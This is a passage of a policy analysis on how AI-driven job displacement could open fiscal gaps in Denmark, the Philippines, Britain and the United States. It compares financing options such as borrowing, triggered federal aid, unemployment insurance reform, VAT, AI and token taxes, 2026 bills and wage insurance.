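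Danish employers can lay people off fairly easily, but the state supports laid-off workers for up to two years, and job centers push them to look for work and take training. Denmark spends more than 1 percent of GDP on these job-search and training programs, compared with about 0.1 percent in the United States. Salaried staff usually get at least three months' notice, and up to six for long service, so office workers displaced by AI would keep paying full income tax for several months after their employer decided to let them go.

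The best test of the job centers is a randomized trial from 2005 and 2006. Officials in two Danish counties gave some newly unemployed people earlier and more frequent meetings, followed by compulsory training. Half of that group had left unemployment after about 11.5 weeks, compared with 14 weeks in the control group. If displaced office workers responded the same way, the gap would shrink by almost a fifth. But the Danish economy was booming, and part of the effect seems to have come from people hurrying to find work before the compulsory courses began. That pressure helps when there are vacancies, but it would help much less if AI had reduced hiring across most office jobs.

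Denmark also collects some tax on foreign companies' AI profits through its pension funds. The funds own assets worth about twice the country's GDP, many of them abroad, and the state taxes their returns at 15.3 percent every year, including gains on shares they haven't sold. If a third of the assets were shares and prices rose by 10 percent, the tax would bring in about 1 percent of GDP. After a crash, the funds could deduct their losses from later gains, so the revenue would disappear for a while.

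Danish support for unemployed workers has limits. In 2010 the government cut the maximum length of unemployment benefits from four years to two, and in 2025 it agreed to cut spending on job centers. Denmark also ties its currency to the euro, so its central bank can't cut interest rates on its own to help people find work.

### The Philippines

Call centers and other outsourced office work bring the Philippines about $40 billion a year, or roughly 8 percent of GDP, and employ nearly 2 million people. Most of the customers are foreign companies. If an American bank replaces a call center in Manila with software, the bank saves money, but the Philippines loses jobs and export income, and its GDP falls. Because the productivity gain goes to the United States, the Philippines has no reason to expect the extra output that is supposed to close the fiscal gap.

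If the Philippine call center industry lost a quarter of its business, GDP would fall by about 2 percent. National taxes bring in about 14 percent of GDP, so the government would lose roughly 0.3 percent of GDP a year, not counting lost taxes from the shops and landlords who depend on call center wages. Benefits would add almost nothing to the government's costs, because unemployment insurance pays half of a worker's insured salary for at most two months, up to about 20,000 pesos ($350) in all. Employers that replace workers with labor-saving devices must pay them at least a month's wages for each year of service, so firms would bear some of the cost.

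The Philippine government's loss would be much smaller than Germany's because its taxes and benefits are small, and workers would bear most of the damage. The country would also earn fewer dollars, which would probably weaken the peso and raise the cost of repaying foreign-currency debt, about a third of the national government's total. Borrowing is already expensive. Manila Bulletin's *Philippines' debt cleanup stalled by elevated interest costs* (2026) reports that Moody's expects interest payments to take a growing share of revenue over the following two years.

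Georgieva (2026), in *The World Can’t Afford to Get AI Wrong*, cites IMF research that employers' demand for workers in highly exposed occupations has fallen by about 10 percent in the Asia-Pacific region, while demand for people who can use AI is growing. Georgieva, who heads the IMF, adds that there is no apparent effect so far on the job market as a whole.

AI might also help the Philippines collect more of the tax people already owe. Digital tax administration could add up to 1.3 percent of GDP to revenue in countries with weak enforcement, according to Moody's, which cites IMF data (Bove 2026, *Before AI gains materialize*). That upper limit is four times the loss in the example, but reaching it would take years of investment in the tax office.

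### Where the profits end up

Most rich countries, like the Philippines, buy AI from abroad. In late 2025 the IMF ran a closed simulation with about 50 experts from organizations including Google DeepMind, RAND and the Federal Reserve. InternetUA's *МВФ назвав несподівану загрозу штучного інтелекту для економіки* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a Bloomberg report, says the participants were most worried about office workers, who pay much of the income tax in many countries. The IMF warned that the countries most at risk are those that use AI without developing it, a group that includes nearly every country except the United States and China.

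Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), the official forecaster, has put numbers on the shift from wages to profits. In OBR's *Fiscal risks and sustainability* (2026), wages and salaries fall from 40 percent of GDP in 2030–31 to 20 percent in 2075–76, while GDP stays on its original path. Tax then falls from about 38 percent of GDP to under 35. The arithmetic is simple:

Lost tax = 20 points of GDP × (46% tax on wages − 27% tax on profits) = 3.8 points of GDP

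The OBR calls the scenario highly stylized and says its fall in wages is at the upper end of research estimates. The scenario is also very slow, with tax revenue falling by less than 0.1 points of GDP a year, so it describes a permanent change in the tax base more than a timing gap. At the same tax rates, Britain would lose about 0.4 percent of GDP in tax if 5 percent of British wages, or 2 percent of GDP, suddenly became profit. The loss would be 0.9 percent if foreign companies earned all of that profit and Britain could not tax it. The OBR lists gains that accrue offshore as a risk but leaves them out of the scenario, along with extra spending on unemployment.

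*When AI Grows the Economy but Shrinks the Tax Base*, by Ieong, Saputra and colleagues, includes both in simulations of six scenarios for an average OECD country over ten years. Total tax revenue is roughly flat in the most favorable scenario and 15 percent lower in the least favorable. After support for displaced workers, the worst loss reaches 28 percent. In a country that collects the average 34 percent of GDP in tax, that is more than 9 percent of GDP a year, several times the largest gap in the worked example. Ieong and colleagues say the results are not predictions, and a loss of that size would require very heavy displacement and a government that left its tax laws unchanged for a decade.

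### How long governments would have to wait

In February 2026, Bove reports, Moody's analysts warned against treating AI as an "immediate fiscal windfall", because governments must pay for infrastructure and support for workers before productivity rises. They added that a fall in labor tax revenue could cancel out or exceed the other tax gains from AI. The worked example omits the cost of infrastructure. China's state grid companies plan to spend 5 trillion yuan, about 4 percent of GDP, on expansion for AI and data centers. Qatar's sovereign wealth fund has announced a data center project worth 9 percent of the country's GDP. Much of the borrowing for such projects sits outside the official budget, but governments could end up responsible for it if the projects fail.

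Fitch issued a shorter warning in July 2026. It expects efficiency gains but sees risks from "labour displacement and eroding tax bases, especially in developed markets", according to ANI's *AI driving credit risk, may threaten jobs and tax revenues*. The emphasis on developed countries fits the figures above, since those countries tax wages most heavily and pay the largest benefits. In these warnings, neither agency forecasts that displacement will happen soon.

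The official forecasts disagree widely on how quickly growth would help. Germany's second-year gap of 1.4 percent of GDP would need about 3.6 percent of extra output to close:

| Forecast | Extra growth a year | Years to close the gap, once growth starts |
|---|---|---|
| Moody's, average of 106 countries | 1.5 points | Between 2 and 3 |
| Georgieva, world economy | 0.5 points | About 7 |
| OBR, central estimate for Britain | 0.2 points | About 18 |

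The three forecasts cover different places, and none is specific to Germany. Still, whether a government needs to borrow for three years or eighteen depends more on which forecast is used than on its benefit rules. The OBR's own range runs from under 0.1 to 0.8 points.

Most governments would begin that wait with heavy debts. According to the IMF's *Fiscal Policy under Pressure* (2026), global public debt reached just under 94 percent of GDP in 2025 and will reach 100 percent in 2029, a year earlier than the IMF had projected in 2025. Georgieva has asked governments to re-examine their medium-term budget plans with AI in mind and to keep unemployment insurance in place, but she acknowledges that high debt will force hard choices.

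Higher interest rates could cost governments more than the layoffs. The IMF notes that the yield on ten-year British government bonds rose from 4.23 to 4.83 percent in about a month in early 2026, after war broke out in the Middle East. With British debt at 94 percent of GDP, a lasting rise of that size would eventually add almost 0.6 percent of GDP to yearly interest costs, about half of the main-case gap. The same rise would add less than 0.2 percent of GDP in Denmark, where debt is 30 percent of GDP.

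## How could governments finance the gap?

Money to cover the timing gap is most useful if it arrives within months of the layoffs, continues even if the extra output never arrives, and reaches the governments that can't borrow. Few options do all three. The table rates the main options for the United States.

| Option | Money within months of the layoffs? | Works if output gains never come? | Reaches the states? |
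|---|---|---|---|
| Federal borrowing | Yes | For some years, at a rising cost | Only if Congress passes the money on |
| Automatic federal aid to states | Yes, if Congress has set it up beforehand | Only if the aid doesn't switch itself off | Yes |
| Larger UI trust funds and rainy day funds | Yes, if states have saved beforehand | Until the reserves run out | Yes |
| A national consumption tax | No, unless Congress passes it well ahead | Yes | Only if Congress shares the revenue |
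| Higher taxes on profits and capital gains | Within about a year | Partly, because profits can rise without growth | Not directly |
| A tax on the use of AI | Within a year or two | Partly | Not directly, unless states levy it |
| Insurance for workers who take lower-paid jobs | It lowers costs rather than raising money | Only where there are jobs to take | Yes, through income tax |

### Borrowing against future output

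The usual argument for borrowing is that AI will make people richer later, so they can afford to help those who lose jobs now. Dynan and colleagues doubt that economic theory settles the matter. Faster future growth is a reason to spend more today, but AI could also raise the return on investment, which is a reason to save more. A simpler argument for borrowing in the first years of a gap is that tax increases and benefit cuts would reduce household spending when layoffs were already reducing it.

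Borrowing is risky because the extra output may come late or not at all. If the government borrowed to cover the main-case gap of 1.2 percent of GDP for ten years, federal debt in 2036 would be about 132 percent of GDP instead of the 120 percent CBO projects. At 4 percent interest, the extra debt would cost about 0.5 percent of GDP a year. Congress would then need tax increases or spending cuts worth 1.7 percent of GDP. The United States could bear that, but it is about 40 percent more than the 1.2 percent needed at the start.

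Interest rates could rise before output does. Dynan and colleagues note that CBO expects rates to increase by roughly as much as productivity growth does. If investors came to expect an extra half a percentage point of growth and rates rose by the same amount, interest on a debt of about 100 percent of GDP would eventually cost another 0.5 percent of GDP a year.

Congress could limit the risk by approving the borrowing and, at the same time, passing a tax increase that takes effect a few years later. Japan tried this in 2012, when it scheduled two increases in its consumption tax for 2014 and 2015. The first took effect on time, but the government postponed the second twice, until 2019.

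Governments with weak credit need another institution to borrow for them. Under a pandemic program that has since ended, the European Union borrowed jointly and lent about €98 billion to 19 of its members, mainly to pay for short-time work. This let heavily indebted members pay the EU's lower interest rate. A country outside such a union, like the Philippines, would probably have to turn to the IMF or the World Bank.

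### What federal aid to states achieved

Congress sent states emergency money in both of the last two recessions, with very different results. In 2009, much of it came as a higher federal share of Medicaid costs. Chodorow-Reich, Feiveson and colleagues (2012), in *Does State Fiscal Relief During Recessions Increase Employment?*, compared states that received different amounts of this money because of their Medicaid spending before the recession. Each $100,000 of aid supported 3.8 job-years (one job for one year), or about $26,000 per job-year. Most of the jobs were outside government, health care and education.

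The pandemic aid was several times larger and did much less for employment. Small states get more aid per resident because they have more members of Congress per resident. Clemens, Hoxie and Veuger (2022), in *Was Pandemic Fiscal Relief Effective Fiscal Stimulus?*, used this difference to estimate that the federal government spent $855,000 for each state or local government job-year it preserved. They found little or no effect on the wider economy.

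State revenue had largely recovered by the time the last big installment of federal pandemic aid arrived in 2021, so much of the money went to governments with no shortfall to fill. It still had benefits that don't show up in job counts, such as refilling unemployment insurance trust funds. The 2009 aid ended too early. Both times, Congress had to guess how long the slump would last.

### Aid that starts automatically

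A trigger written into law would remove the need to guess when aid to states should start and stop. The law would set a threshold for a specific statistic, and states would receive money for as long as the statistic stayed past it.

Medicaid is the easiest program for sending federal aid to states, because the federal government already pays a share of every state's bill. The example state with a $500 billion economy loses about $930 million of general revenue a year. Its Medicaid program probably costs about $14.5 billion. Perhaps a fifth of that goes to expansion adults, for whom the federal government already pays 90 percent. Raising the federal share of the rest by 6.2 percentage points, as Congress did in 2020, would bring the state about $700 million a year, or three quarters of its loss. The same increase in every state would cost the federal government about $45 billion a year, around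 an eighth of the main-case gap.

Choosing the statistic that triggers aid is harder. A trigger based only on the unemployment rate could miss displacement, which can push people out of the labor force. In November 2026, for example, the country lost jobs and the unemployment rate fell. In 2011 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, published a prototype that avoids this problem. Aid starts when the share of the population with jobs falls in at least 26 states, and each state's portion depends on its rise in unemployment and fall in wages.

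The wage measure suits displacement well, but the GAO design has two weaknesses. Aid would not start if layoffs were concentrated in a dozen states with many office jobs. The design also compares each year with the one before, so aid would stop once employment stopped falling, even if it stayed low. Comparing with a fixed earlier year would keep the aid going, but Congress would then have to decide when a loss had become permanent and states should adjust to it.

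Several groups also want triggers for payments to workers. OpenAI's *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy* calls for cash, training and wage insurance that expand when disruption from AI passes set thresholds. Third Way proposes a national minimum unemployment benefit that lasts longer when layoffs surge. Its plan would drain state trust funds faster unless federal money paid for the extra weeks. Dynan and colleagues suggest Congress could start small programs now and let a trigger enlarge them. They point out that much of the debate about Chinese imports happened after the damage was entrenched. Congress has not passed an automatic increase in the federal share of Medicaid.

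### Saving before the layoffs

States can strengthen their own unemployment insurance trust funds without Congress. Raderman (2026) argues in *Back to the base-ics*, a study for the Niskanen Center think tank, that the taxable wage base, the amount of each worker's pay subject to the tax, matters more for solvency than any other part of the system. The federal tax initially covered an employer's whole payroll. Congress soon limited it to the first $3,000 of each worker's pay, which still covered more than 90 percent of wages. Congress has raised that limit only three times since 1940, whereas Social Security's limit has risen with wages since the 1970s.

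Twenty-two states now automatically raise their taxable wage base for unemployment insurance (UI) as wages grow, and employers there pay UI tax on about half of all wages. In the other 28 states, the taxed share has fallen from 30 percent in 2000 to around 20 percent. Those states charge higher tax rates but collect less relative to the size of their economies, and they pay less generous benefits. Eight of the 28 raise the base when the trust fund runs low, but only by small amounts, and by the mid-2010s those eight raised no more than the states that relied on their legislatures. Raderman recommends that all 28 set the base at a fixed share of the average state wage.

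California could double its taxable wage base to $14,000, the median for all states in 2025, and leave tax rates alone. Its $4.8 billion of yearly UI revenue would then not quite double, because some people earn under $14,000 a year. An extra $4 billion would turn the 2024 shortfall of $2.3 billion into a surplus of $1.7 billion. Repaying the $21.4 billion federal loan at that pace would still take more than twelve years.

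Employers would pay at most $434 more a year for each worker. That would add 0.4 percent to the cost of a $100,000 job but more than 2 percent to the cost of a $20,000 part-time job, so the increase would matter most in restaurants and shops. Employers usually recover payroll taxes by giving smaller raises, which is hard to do with workers near the minimum wage. Hiring is already slow, which is a reason to phase in the increase. But waiting is worse, because a state that borrows during a wave of layoffs has to raise taxes on employers afterward anyway.

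A broad tax base for unemployment insurance fills a state's fund faster before layoffs but loses more revenue during them, so states would gain most by adopting it early. When a $100,000 job disappears, California's fund loses at most $434 a year, while a state that taxes the first $70,000 of pay at 1.5 percent loses $1,050.

Raderman would also reduce experience rating because it makes employers wary of applicants with patchy work histories and gives some firms a reason to contest valid claims. Muresianu agrees in *When Taxing AI, Don't Reinvent the Wheel*, published by the Tax Foundation, which generally favors lower taxes. The reform would remove one of the few costs a firm bears when it lays people off, but a firm that automates and shrinks already escapes most of that cost, so the reform would sacrifice little.

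A larger rainy day fund would protect the general budget, which UI taxes can't legally support. In the worked example, the state's shortfall totals about 73 days of spending, and the median state has 47.9 days saved. Saving the other 25 days over five years would take about 1.4 percent of spending a year. That is difficult when budgets are almost flat, but a state with many investors could follow Massachusetts and save unusually large capital gains revenue while share prices are high.

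### Taxing what people spend

Korinek and Lockwood argue for consumption taxes using a formal model in which wages shrink as a share of income. As capital's share approaches 100 percent, the maximum revenue from a wage tax falls toward zero. A consumption tax still raises revenue because it applies to spending from any source. If a worker spends $50,000 of wages and a retired investor spends $50,000 of savings, a wage tax collects only from the worker, while a consumption tax collects the same amount from both. A constant-rate consumption tax is equivalent to a wage tax plus a one-time tax on existing wealth, and it doesn't penalize saving.

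A 5 percent VAT could raise about enough to cover the main-case gap. Household spending in the United States equals about 68 percent of GDP. If the tax applied to half of that spending, leaving out items such as rent and health care, it would raise 1.7 percent of GDP. Official estimates usually subtract about a quarter, because the tax lowers the wages and profits on which people pay other taxes. That leaves about 1.3 percent of GDP, slightly more than the gap. The revenue would continue even if output did not grow.

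People who had gained nothing from AI would pay most of the VAT, at least in the early years, because shareholders save much of their income and pay the tax only when they spend. A laid-off worker living on $600 a week would pay about $15 a week. Paying every adult $500 a year would more than offset the tax for many poorer households, but it would use up about a third of the revenue.

A VAT is also slow to set up. Australia fought an election over its version in 1998, passed the law in 1999 and began collecting the tax in July 2000. Korinek and Lockwood therefore want governments to strengthen consumption taxes now. Delay would do less harm to the long-run goal of taxing AI fortunes, because a consumption tax can still reach large gains that investors have made but not yet spent, as Dynan and colleagues note.

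Australia's design would also help the states, because the national government passes all the revenue to them. The United States would need a similar rule. Muresianu also supports an American VAT, arguing that consumption taxes are more stable and do less damage to growth, but wants part of the revenue to replace income tax. Congress could not use that part to close the gap, and it shows little sign of passing a VAT. Al Ullman, who chaired the House committee that writes tax laws, proposed one in 1979 and lost his seat the next year.

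### Taxing profits and AI itself

In April 2026, OpenAI proposed shifting taxes from labor to capital. Its paper, *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), calls the ideas "intentionally early and exploratory". Fortune (2026) reports that the paper suggests higher taxes on top capital gains, corporate income and lasting profits from AI, and perhaps "taxes related to automated labor". It gives no tax rates or method of collection, according to PYMNTS (*OpenAI Calls for AI Taxes to Protect Safety Nets*). The proposal is notable mainly because OpenAI would owe such taxes itself. Axios (*OpenAI proposes new AI doom scenario*, 2026) judged many of the ideas politically implausible unless AI causes severe disruption.

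A higher corporate rate would be the quickest of these taxes to collect, since companies pay estimated tax every quarter. But a 26 percent rate would replace the federal tax on a $100,000 salary only if the employer kept the whole saving as taxable profit. Dynan and colleagues warn that higher taxes on capital also discourage investment, and that companies can move investment abroad.

**Taxes on AI use.** These proposals would tax computing power or tokens, the small pieces of text that AI models read and write. PYMNTS describes two versions, one paid by data center operators and the other by customers, who would pay by the token. Both would raise little compared with the wage taxes at stake. If an insurer replaces a $100,000 worker with software that costs $10,000 a year, a 10 percent tax on the software raises $1,000, while the federal government loses $28,470. To cover the main-case gap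 of $390 billion, a 10 percent tax would need AI sales of $3.9 trillion, or 12 percent of GDP.

Falling AI prices would make the gap harder to finance with a tax on AI use. If the price fell by two thirds in a year, a percentage tax would collect two thirds less for the same work. A fixed charge per token would still raise the same amount, but its share of the price would triple.

Korinek and Lockwood would apply token taxes only to households at first, since a tax on business use would raise the cost of production and discourage useful investment. A family would pay tax on its chatbot subscription, while an insurer that used the same model to settle claims would not. The Philippines has had a similar system since 2025, when it began charging its 12 percent VAT on digital services from abroad, and businesses can generally reclaim the tax. Exempting business use is sensible tax design, but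 it means that a token tax collects nothing from companies that replace their staff with AI. Korinek and Lockwood would not tax computing power and robots until the distant stage when AI systems reinvest most of what they earn.

Muresianu opposes any special tax on AI, arguing that countries that adopt new technology slowly fall behind and that the corporate tax already covers AI profits. He also denies that the tax code favors automation, because firms can deduct wages in full but must spread the cost of many long-lived investments over several years. He is right about the corporate tax, but he leaves out payroll taxes, which add $15,300 to the tax on a $100,000 salary and nothing to the tax on software. Dynan and colleagues cite research by Acemoglu and others that concludes the tax code as a whole favors capital.

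Some supporters of an AI tax want it to slow adoption so that workers have time to adjust. Slower job losses would make the gap much smaller. But an employer that saves $97,650 by replacing a worker would still save $96,650 after a 10 percent tax on the software, and would almost certainly still replace the worker.

### Bills in 2026

Proposals multiplied in the months before the November elections. Brookings' *Getting to all-of-the-above* (2026) calls the result "a soup, not a plan". *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026), a Vanderbilt University catalogue, covers local, state and federal options, including data center taxes and a robot tax. Roll Call's *Artificial intelligence becomes ripe target for taxes* (2026) describes plans in Congress to tax tokens and the electricity that data centers use.

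The three federal bills that go furthest would all tax technology companies. Senator Bernie Sanders's bill would make the biggest AI companies pay a one-time 50 percent tax in their own stock (PYMNTS, *Senate Bill Would Require AI Firms to Yield Half Ownership to Public*, 2026). Representative Greg Casar's bill would tax large AI companies to create public jobs (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers*, 2026). The jobs program is meant for a period of mass unemployment (Osmonbekov, *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*, 2026). Senator Mark Kelly's bill would use taxes on technology companies to help workers (Roll Call, *Tech taxes would drive Kelly’s labor-focused ‘AI Horizon Fund’*, 2026).

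The Connecticut General Assembly's *Raised Bill No. 515* (2026) would charge employers in any year when their productivity rises while their payroll shrinks. It would exempt gains from AI that helps existing staff. BillTrack50 (2025), a legislation tracker, lists a New York surcharge on corporations that displace more than a set number of workers. A New Jersey bill would require 90 days' notice of large layoffs caused by AI and add 26 weeks of unemployment benefits, according to MultiState's *AI Workforce Protection Bills Emerge as States Weigh Job Displacement Risks*.

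| Proposal | How it would raise or spend money | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Sanders bill | 50 percent of the stock of the largest AI companies, held in a public fund | Introduced June 2026 |
| AI Tax and Work Protection Act (Casar) | Tax on large AI companies, spent on public jobs | Introduced August 2026 |
| AI Horizon Fund (Kelly) | Taxes on technology companies, spent on affected workers | Proposed September 2026 |
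| Connecticut Bill 515 | Yearly surcharge on employers that cut payroll as productivity rises | Raised in the 2026 session |
| New York surcharge | Tax on corporations that displace workers with AI | In committee, January 2026 |
| New Jersey AI Workforce Transition Act | 26 extra weeks of unemployment benefits | Proposed |

Congress had passed none of the three federal bills by early December. News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) reported in September that the only AI measure with a plausible chance of passing before the elections was a weak one about electricity costs. Bills that don't pass expire when the new Congress meets in January 2027 and would have to be reintroduced. MultiState says state taxes on displacement have struggled to win support. Connecticut has enacted a law to study AI's effects on its workforce, including ways to track displacement.

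The Sanders bill would give the public an unusually good hedge, because AI shares would probably rise most in the futures where AI replaces the most workers. The hedge would fail if competition among AI companies destroyed their profits while employers kept replacing people. A fund that paid out 5 percent of its value a year, as Alaska's does, would need about $7.8 trillion to cover the main-case gap. Under the Connecticut surcharge, a new company that uses AI from its first day would have no earlier payroll to compare with, so it could take customers from established employers without ever owing the charge.

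### Insurance for lower pay

Governments can also shrink the gap by getting people back to work sooner. One way is wage insurance, which pays people who accept a lower-paid job part of the difference in pay for a limited time. *A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era*, Litan's 2026 Brookings proposal, offers new details and costs for protecting workers from disruption by AI. Litan and the economist Lori Kletzer had proposed wage insurance in 2001.

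The cost of wage insurance depends on how many people find jobs and how much pay they lose. Suppose an $80,000 worker takes a job that pays 15 percent less, and the insurance covers half of the loss for two years. The worker would receive $6,000 a year, or $12,000 in all, about the same as 26 weeks of average unemployment benefits. The new job would yield about $17,000 a year in federal and state taxes. If all 8 million displaced workers in the main case qualified, the insurance would cost $48 billion a year, compared with $182 billion a year for the benefits assumed in that case. If only half of them found jobs, the insurance would cost half as much, but the other 4 million people would get nothing from it.

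The best evidence that wage insurance can pay for itself comes from Trade Adjustment Assistance, an American program that helped people who lost jobs to imports. It offered wage insurance only to workers aged 50 or over. Hyman, Kovak and Leive compared people just above and just below that age, according to Equitable Growth's *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers* (2026). Eligible workers were 8 to 17 percent more likely to have a job over the next two years, and they earned $18,000 more over four years. The extra tax revenue and lower benefit spending more than covered the cost.

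The result may not hold if millions of people are displaced at once. A few insured workers can take jobs that would otherwise have gone to others without changing the labor market much, but millions would compete with each other for the same openings. Dynan and colleagues add that wage insurance may encourage people to settle for a worse job, although one study they cite found no notable long-run difference in earnings.

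### Why Trade Adjustment Assistance reached so few people

When the program began in 1962, applicants had to show that trade agreements were the major cause of their job loss, and in more than six years the government approved none of the 26 applications it received. Congress loosened the rules in 1974, and officials certified 1.3 million workers between 1975 and 1981. After Congress cut the benefits and the Reagan administration applied the rules more strictly, the approval rate fell from 81 percent in 1980 to below 15 percent in 1981 and 1982.

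Trade Adjustment Assistance was small when Chinese imports eliminated up to 2 million jobs. Between 2004 and 2006 it covered only about 130,000 workers a year, and fewer than 50,000 a year started training. Even successful applicants often waited months or years because an official first had to investigate why the layoffs had happened. Workers who lost their jobs after June 2022 can't join because Congress let the program lapse.

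Solon, a fellow at the Hudson Institute, and Gramm, a former senator, argue that past efforts of this kind did little for workers in transition and raised costs for everyone else. Some evaluations support them. A 2012 study for the Labor Department estimated that the program had a net cost to society of $53,802 per participant, but it followed people for only four years, during the Great Recession. Hyman later used 20 years of census data to compare workers whose cases happened to go to lenient or strict investigators. Workers who got retraining earned about $50,000 more over ten years, after giving up roughly $10,000 while they studied, though the advantage faded with time. The program seems to have helped many of the people it reached, and its worst failure was reaching so few.

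A program that required proof that AI caused a layoff would probably repeat that failure. An employer can lay people off because of new software, weak sales and high interest rates at the same time. New Jersey's extra weeks of benefits would have the same problem if workers had to prove that AI displaced them. Unemployment insurance avoids it because a laid-off worker usually has to show only that she didn't quit and wasn't fired for misconduct.

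Covering every laid-off worker would be simpler but cost more. Dynan and colleagues suggest a compromise that relies on facts officials can check quickly, such as a mass layoff, shrinking employment in the worker's occupation, or a large drop in pay at the next job. Equitable Growth proposes that workers in high-risk occupations qualify automatically when they lose their jobs, with a legal limit on how many days approval can take.
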